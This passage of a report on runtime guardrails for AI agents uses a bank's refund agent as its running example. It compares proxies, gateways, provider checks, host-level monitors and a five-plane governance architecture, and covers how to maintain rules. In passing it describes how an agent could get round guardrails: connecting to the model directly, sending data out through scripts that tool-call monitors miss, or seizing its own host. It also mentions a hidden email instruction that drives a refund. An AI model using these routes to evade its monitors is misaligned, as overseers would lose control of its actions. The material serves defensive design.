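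| Shared gateway | Calls from many applications, but not the work inside them | A central team | An application connects directly to the model or tool | Every application that uses it |
| Model provider | Requests to its own model and the answers, and possibly activations | The provider, and customers within the settings it offers | The application uses another provider's model | Usually the model as well |

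NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, can run in the first three places. NVIDIA's *LangGraph Integration* describes it as a library. Developers who use the LangGraph framework to build an agent as a network of steps can wrap those steps in guardrails, and each agent can have its own configuration. The library runs in the same program as the agent it checks, and it meets the first requirement only if the developers wrap every step that matters.

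The toolkit can also run as a separate service. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a setup that keeps the rules in a settings file outside the application, which only people with sufficient permissions can create. Detectors for personal data and fixed text patterns run inside the service without calling a language model. An application can send text to the service only for checking, but this protects users only if the application does so every time and acts on the result.

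A proxy removes that dependence by sitting between the agent and the model. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses one for a bank's service agent, which might otherwise explain cheque fraud or help a customer bake a chocolate cake. The proxy inspects the agent's requests without any change to the agent's code. In the set-up described in Alauda's *NeMo Guardrails*, the proxy passes only permitted requests to the model and answers blocked ones itself.

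This arrangement also helps with interoperability, a guardrail's ability to work with different systems and interfaces. The proxy accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's interface, which many applications already use. But an agent with the model's address and a valid key can still bypass the proxy, so the bank has to block direct connections separately.

A proxy in front of the model also misses part of the agent's work. Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines* (2026) explains that such a proxy can inspect the exchange with the model but not the actions that follow, while a proxy in front of the tools can inspect the calls but not the conversation behind them. This is correct, although Traefik has an interest in saying so because it sells a product that covers both. In the refund case, the model proxy could find the hidden instruction in the email, and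 the tool proxy could compare the payment with the original charge.

In a shared gateway, one configuration can cover many applications. NVIDIA's *Running Inference with Guardrails* describes "virtual models" that run the same checks before and after each model call for every application that uses them. According to *Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy*, the French cloud company OVHcloud centralised redaction because employees had been removing secrets from prompts with their own scripts, and the results came to differ between teams. Its proxy now replaces each password or network address with a numbered placeholder before sending the prompt, then restores the real value in the answer.

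*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a central gateway as simpler to operate and audit, but warns that it can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Suppose 20 applications fail closed, and each guardrail process is down for 43 minutes a month. The total downtime is 860 application-minutes whether the applications have separate guardrail processes or share one gateway. Separate processes spread the downtime over the month, while a gateway outage stops all 20 applications at once. The bank can reduce this risk by running spare copies of the gateway.

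The same guide notes that a gateway cannot enforce rules on an agent's reasoning, what it reads from memory or its actions inside a sandbox. It describes a combined setup in which a process beside each agent checks permissions and removes personal data, while a central gateway enforces budgets and links records across agents.

Guardrails run by model providers differ most in how far an operator can customize them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four providers. AWS sells a configurable layer, and Google's Vertex lets customers set a threshold for each category of harm. Anthropic enforces its own usage policy on its servers and sends customers a signal when it refuses a request. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the application has to call.

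An application that uses Anthropic's model cannot avoid the checks Anthropic runs on its own servers, but calling OpenAI's moderation service is optional. A provider is also in the best position to use probes, since it has the model's activations. But it normally cannot see a payment that the customer's software makes, and a general usage policy would not include the bank's ban on showing balances.

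### Closing the other routes

Agents often write and run their own code, which makes it harder to check every operation. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at the level of tool calls detect only the actions that an agent declares. If an agent calls a tool that runs a script, and the script sends data to a website, such a monitor would detect that the script was running but not necessarily what it sent. *Kairos* instead places the monitor on the host computer, where all the agent's incoming and outgoing traffic must pass through it.

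*Stop Means Stop* (2026) enforces a similar restriction through the operating system, which lets a tool make network connections only to the guardrail. Effects that need no network connection, such as a change to a shared file that another program then acts on, require separate restrictions.

The systems that receive the agent's requests can also reject any change that does not carry credentials from the guardrail, as in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026). If the bank's payment system did this, an agent that reached it by another route still could not pay anyone. This is probably the most useful of these measures for a bank, because it protects the money even if the map of possible routes is incomplete.

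Separate hardware makes a guardrail harder to tamper with. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry, a monitor that runs on a different processor from the agent, on the path between the agent and its model. If the agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can isolate and stop it. An agent that gained control of its own computer would still have to break into a second device to disable the monitor. However, an operator can move Sentry only to data centres with supported hardware.

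### The five-plane reference architecture

Companies already have firewalls, login systems and data controls, each with its own rules. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that an agent's action can pass each of these checks and still break the company's policy, because none of them has the full context. The architecture, published in June 2026, therefore makes each decision in one place, the reasoning plane, and has four existing systems carry it out. For the €35 refund, the work could divide as follows:

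- The reasoning plane compares the refund with the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the permissions of everyone who delegated the task.
- The network plane lets the agent connect to the payment system.
- The identity plane issues a short-lived credential that is valid only for this refund.
- The endpoint plane checks that the agent is running on an approved computer with the right settings.
- The data plane limits the agent's search to this customer's records.

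If a plane that must confirm before an action cannot do its part, the system fails closed and blocks the action. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from the formation of a plan to the sealing of the record. It can allow, deny, pause, escalate, change, defer or reverse an action, or narrow the agent's permissions.

Checking at seven points is practical only if each decision is quick, so Tallam recommends running the reasoning plane in the same program as the agent or in a process beside it. In a test with 32 policy clauses and 20,000 repetitions, the average decision took between 4.9 and 15.4 microseconds, depending on how many people and agents had delegated the task. In every case, 99% of decisions took at most 18.4 microseconds. Seven decisions at the slowest average take about 0.1 milliseconds. If each also needed a one-millisecond trip to a distant gateway, the total would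 rise to about 7.1 milliseconds.

Decisions for a delegation chain of four took less than half as long as those for a chain of one. A longer chain should require more work, so part of the variation is probably measurement noise. This hardly affects the main result, because even the slowest decisions took a tiny fraction of the 100 milliseconds or more that Tallam assumes for an agent's action.

The test covered only the core that applies the policy, and simulated the agent and the other four planes. Tallam expects issuing a credential to take tens of milliseconds, and a detailed check of data could take seconds. If the credential takes 30 milliseconds, a 15-microsecond decision adds only 0.05%. The decision is fast because it compares structured facts. A language-model judge at the same point would be thousands of times slower.

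Of the three requirements, completeness depends on the software the design connects to. Every agent framework lets a guardrail intervene at the tool call, but few let it intervene when the agent forms its plan, which Tallam considers the most valuable point. The reasoning plane must also be secure, because anyone who controlled it would control every decision. Running it as a separate process beside the agent therefore seems safer than running it as a library, and should still be fast enough. For verification, the core calculated the agents' permissions correctly in all 5,000 random test cases, which is encouraging but does not prove that it is always correct.

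The architecture's strongest point is traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision came about. Each record lists the person who delegated the task, the policy clauses that applied and the result at each plane. It also contains a code that depends on the previous record, so a deletion breaks the chain of records. In 2,000 trials, this method detected 88.2% of deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the chain, because no later record depended on the missing one. Adding a regular signed statement of the latest record allowed the system to detect every deletion.

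### Rule types and scopes

Shamsujjoha and colleagues describe several ways to set up a guardrail's rules. Uniform rules, such as a ban on showing full card numbers, apply the same way everywhere. Prioritised rules put the most critical or sensitive matters first. Context-dependent rules change with the situation. In an example from the paper's first version, a chatbot follows one privacy law for customers in Europe and another for those in the United States.

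The taxonomy lists hard and soft rules as a further type, but a rule can be hard or soft and also belong to one of the other three types. The European privacy rule is both context-dependent and hard, because it applies only to some customers but has no exceptions for them. An architect should therefore decide when each rule applies and whether anyone may override it.

Uniform rules suit a shared gateway. Context-dependent rules are easier to enforce in or near the application, which already has information such as the customer's country. A gateway can also enforce them if the application passes this information on. The information should come from the verified account, not the conversation, because customers could otherwise change which privacy law is applied by claiming to live somewhere else.

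The taxonomy also sorts rules by scope, and each scope suggests a different owner.

| Scope | Example at the bank | Suitable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Keep the records that the law requires | Compliance department |
| Organisation | Do not show balances in the chat window | Department responsible for customer service |
| Team | Stop a task that uses too much memory | Engineers who run the agent |
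| User | Write short answers | Customer |

The owner should define the rule's condition and the action that follows, while engineers put them into software. For the earlier aim of treating suppliers fairly, the procurement department would have to decide, with legal advice, what counts as unfair and what should happen when it occurs. Otherwise a programmer makes those choices by default. Access to the settings should match this division of work. In the set-up Red Hat describes, for instance, the bank could let the engineers restart the guardrail but not change its rules.

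Rules from different scopes can conflict. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to delete every conversation immediately, but the law requires the bank to keep records of refund decisions for five years. The legal rule is hard and the preference is soft, so the guardrail should first exclude any action that breaks the law, then choose the remaining action that comes closest to what the customer wants:

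1. It keeps the refund decision and the messages that the law requires as evidence.
2. It deletes the rest of the conversation.
3. It keeps the remaining records out of the agent's memory, so that they do not influence later chats.
4. It tells the customer what the bank has kept, why, and when it will delete it.

This is better than rejecting the request, because most of the preference does not conflict with the law. It also requires the bank to label the necessary records in advance, because a language-model judge should not have to interpret a retention law during a chat. In some countries, deletion is a legal right with exceptions, so the conflict may be between two laws. In that case, lawyers have to decide which law takes priority before anyone writes the rule.

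### One policy change in three kinds of guardrail

Suppose the bank extends its ban on showing balances to cover credit limits too. The chatbot may still explain what a credit limit is, but may no longer tell customers their own. The work needed to make this change depends on the kind of guardrail that enforces the ban.

If the guardrail is a fixed rule, a developer adds a condition that compares every amount in the draft with the limit in the customer's account. The tests should include different ways of writing the amount, and harmless drafts that contain the same number, such as "transfers above €2,000 take a day". The new rule will miss "your limit is two thousand" unless it also handles numbers written as words. But the existing rules stay the same, and if the new one blocks a harmless answer, developers can see in the log which condition was responsible. Fixed rules therefore have strong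 interpretability, meaning that people can understand why the guardrail acted.

If the guardrail is a judge that reads a written policy, someone adds a sentence about credit limits. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a judge that looks for confidential information in prompts to coding agents, describes a procedure for such edits. The editor runs the policy on a set of examples, sorts the mistakes, changes the wording and runs the examples again to check that nothing has got worse. When two rounds in a row bring less than 1% improvement, the editor freezes the policy and tests it once on examples kept hidden until then, because repeated edits may fit the wording to the visible examples.

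Uber's results show how much an edit to the rules can help or harm. The revision of its list of permitted requests, mentioned earlier, cut the miss rate from 9.9% to 4.7%. But when Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests, false positives rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. The judge now rejected harmless messages it had previously allowed, so testing only the new rule would not have been enough.

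They concluded that the second list was not worth having. But overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point, which implies that misses fell to roughly 1% or 2%. A bank that worries more about leaks than refused questions might keep the list.

A trained classifier used as a guardrail keeps applying the policy it learned until someone retrains it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) measured the effect of adding a rule without retraining. The rule counted an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contained nothing harmful. On one dataset, the two classifiers that had not learned this rule detected violations of it at a rate about 12 percentage points lower than violations of their own rules.

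To retrain the classifier, the bank needs access to its parameters, suitable computers and labelled examples of both forbidden and permitted answers about credit limits. The bank must then retest every old category and reset the thresholds, because training on the new rule can change any score. *BabelSafe* (2026) reduces this risk by training its guard model in stages, adding new rules while maintaining performance on the old ones. A separate head like the one in SingGuard-NSFA would leave the old scores unchanged.

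Sandoval and Topcu propose another alternative to retraining. They add two small probes that read the classifier's activations, one for cases classified as safe and one for cases classified as unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the classification agrees with the operator's policy, and the system reverses the classification if that probability is below one half. With the probes, recall for the new rule came within 1.8 percentage points of recall for the old ones on the same dataset.

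Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught 29% to 81% of the harmful cases the classifiers had missed. Its effect on false positives ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0, so operators would have to test it on their own traffic. It also needs access to the classifier's activations, which customers of hosted moderation services normally don't have.

| | Edit a fixed rule | Rewrite a judge's policy | Retrain a classifier |
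|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Write one condition | Edit the text and study the mistakes | Collect and label examples, train, reset thresholds |
| Tests needed | The new rule and its overlaps with others | All rules, with hidden examples at the end | All categories, and false positives on ordinary traffic |
| Risk of regression | Low | Moderate | High |
| Explanation of a mistake | The condition that matched | The judge's stated reason, which may be incomplete | Usually only a score |

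A guardrail may also need updating when the traffic changes but the policy doesn't. Shamsujjoha and colleagues define adaptability as adjusting to new threats without manual reconfiguration, as when a chatbot automatically learns to block new offensive terms. Automatic updating is convenient for a list of insults but risky for a hard legal rule, since nobody would have approved the change. For such rules, the guardrail could propose an update for the rule's owner to approve or reject.

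Sandoval and Topcu tested a partly automatic system like this. When the estimated errors increase, it raises an alarm and requests newly labelled examples to update the probes. In 79 of 100 simulations where a new category of harm entered the traffic, this update kept performance close to its earlier level. The other 21 would have needed retraining. The method assumes a supply of new examples, but *LiSA* (2026) points out that failures in real use are rare and that feedback arrives as occasional user reports.

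The table's ranking of effort is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured that effort in working hours. Pal and colleagues rate their chosen judge "low" for operational complexity and a fine-tuned classifier "medium", without giving figures for either. Tallam proposes measuring operators' work and how much policy they must write, but has not done so. Sandoval and Topcu count repairs and limit the number of new labels, but do not report staff time.

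The missing figures could change the ranking, because the guardrail that is quickest to edit may need the most edits. If a rule takes one hour to change and needs 100 changes a year, maintaining it takes 100 hours a year. A judge that takes five hours per change but needs only ten changes a year takes 50. An operator can collect these figures by recording how long each change takes and any mistakes it causes.

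### Replacing the protected model

Suppose the bank keeps its policy but moves its chatbot to a new model. Portability, the ability to use a guardrail with a different system, depends mainly on what the guardrail reads. Fixed rules, judges and classifiers that read text will still run. A probe trained on the old model's activations will not work, because activations have different meanings in the new model, even if there are the same number of them. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes probes as tightly coupled to one model and presents a guardrail that runs independently of the model it protects.

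Who hosts the guardrail also matters when the bank changes providers. The bank loses any checks that its old provider ran. If it runs the guardrail in its own proxy, it can connect the new model behind it without changing the agent's code, provided the new model accepts the same format.

A guardrail may still run after the model is replaced but work less well. The new model might write "€2k" where the old one wrote "€2,000", which the rule on credit limits could miss. It might also answer questions that the old model refused, so the output check would receive harmful drafts that were rare before.

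*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, its prompts, the search ranking or much of the document collection changes. The tests check for new violations, such as a leaked account number or a weaker refusal, and allow the wording of answers to change. For the bank, the tests should also include ordinary questions, since a change in the model's style could cause false alarms.

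The bank should run the same tests when it replaces the model inside a judge, because the new model may interpret the same policy differently. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) suggests recording a fixed identifier for the policy and its version with each result. If the bank also records the versions of the judge and the protected model, it can rerun a disputed case, changing one version at a time, to find out which change altered the verdict.
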